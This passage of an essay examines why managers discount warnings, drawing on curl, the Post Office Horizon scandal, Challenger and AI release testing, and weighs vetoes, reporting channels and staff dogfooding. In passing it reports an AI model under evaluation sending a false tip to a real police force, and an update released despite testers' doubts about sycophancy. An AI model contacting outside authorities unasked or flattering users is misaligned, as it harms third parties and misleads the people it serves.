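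Both organisations had a record of the event and needed a person or software to look at it, rather than a braver employee. The police apparently did not pass the tip on for investigation, so the spam filter that delayed its discovery may also have limited the harm.

### Why managers discount warnings

Managers can't act on every warning, and many warnings prove false. When curl's maintainers could confirm fewer than one report in 20, they were sensible to doubt each new one at first. Some subpostmasters' shortfalls must have come from miscounts or theft, so the Post Office couldn't simply accept every complaint.

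Suppose that one release in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty releases and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease is informative, but because sound releases are so much more common, only 31% of the releases that worry them will be faulty. If delaying a release would prevent the harm, the delay is worthwhile when the harm would be more than about three times as bad as the delay. A manager could reasonably launch despite the testers' doubts if the worst likely outcome is an annoying tone, but should wait if it is a missed allergy.

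An independent second opinion helps a great deal. If another team is equally accurate and also uneasy, the chance of a serious fault rises to 64%. Two testers who have talked each other into the same worry provide less evidence.

Hindsight makes managers look worse than they were, because inquiries examine warnings that came true and not engineers' objections to launches that went well. This makes it hard to judge OpenAI's decision to launch its sycophantic update despite testers' doubts.

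This argument is strongest when warnings are hard to check. Fujitsu's support staff had already checked many of theirs and recorded what they found, and the Post Office's chief executive had asked only for a report. Expecting most warnings to be false gives a manager good reason to limit the time and effort spent investigating them, but it doesn't justify stopping an investigation on the day it begins.

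### What might help a warning get through

A company can give testers or a safety team the authority to block a release, as OpenAI has said it will do when testers object. The evidence that this works is mixed. Thiokol's engineers objected to a Shuttle launch, and the company's recommendation could have held it up, but their managers gave way within one evening. A veto is probably more effective if the person who holds it doesn't report to whoever wants to launch.

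The best experimental support for that kind of independence comes from pollution auditing in Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed who assigned, paid and checked them. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with AI red teams. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming earlier, when changes are easier to make, and involving users in it. Both recommendations follow from what their interviewees described, but the interviews couldn't test them.

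Protected reporting channels let people raise a concern anonymously and without fearing for their jobs. They should help with the fear that Milliken and her colleagues found. They may do less about a reluctance to upset the recipient, which was about as strong by email as face to face in the experiment with 309 people. Subpostmasters had helplines, so a channel is not enough unless someone must investigate and reply.

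The number of reports is an unreliable sign of whether a channel is working. Amy Edmondson found in a 1996 study of hospital units that the better-led teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. A company that rewards managers for having few reports would encourage silence. A better test would be how many reports received an answer, and how quickly.

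Having staff use the public version of a product avoids some of these problems, because the people who can fix a fault experience it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted this practice after complaints about their programming tools, but neither company has published a comparison of how fast staff noticed faults before and after the change. The practice can only help with faults that staff would run into. An engineer who spends the day writing code won't find out that a hospital assistant drops allergies from long notes.

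After the Horizon scandal, BCS (2025), a professional body for computing, joined other organisations in calling for a review of the legal presumption that computer evidence is accurate. BCS puts the number of wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. Weakening the presumption might give companies a reason to check their error logs before going to court, since they could no longer rely on a judge to assume the system was right.

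Anthropic's response to the Philadelphia tip relied less on people passing on warnings. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". While access is off, a model under evaluation can't send a false tip to a real police force, even if no one reads the logs for 72 days. But Anthropic also can't see how its models behave on real websites before customers use them there.
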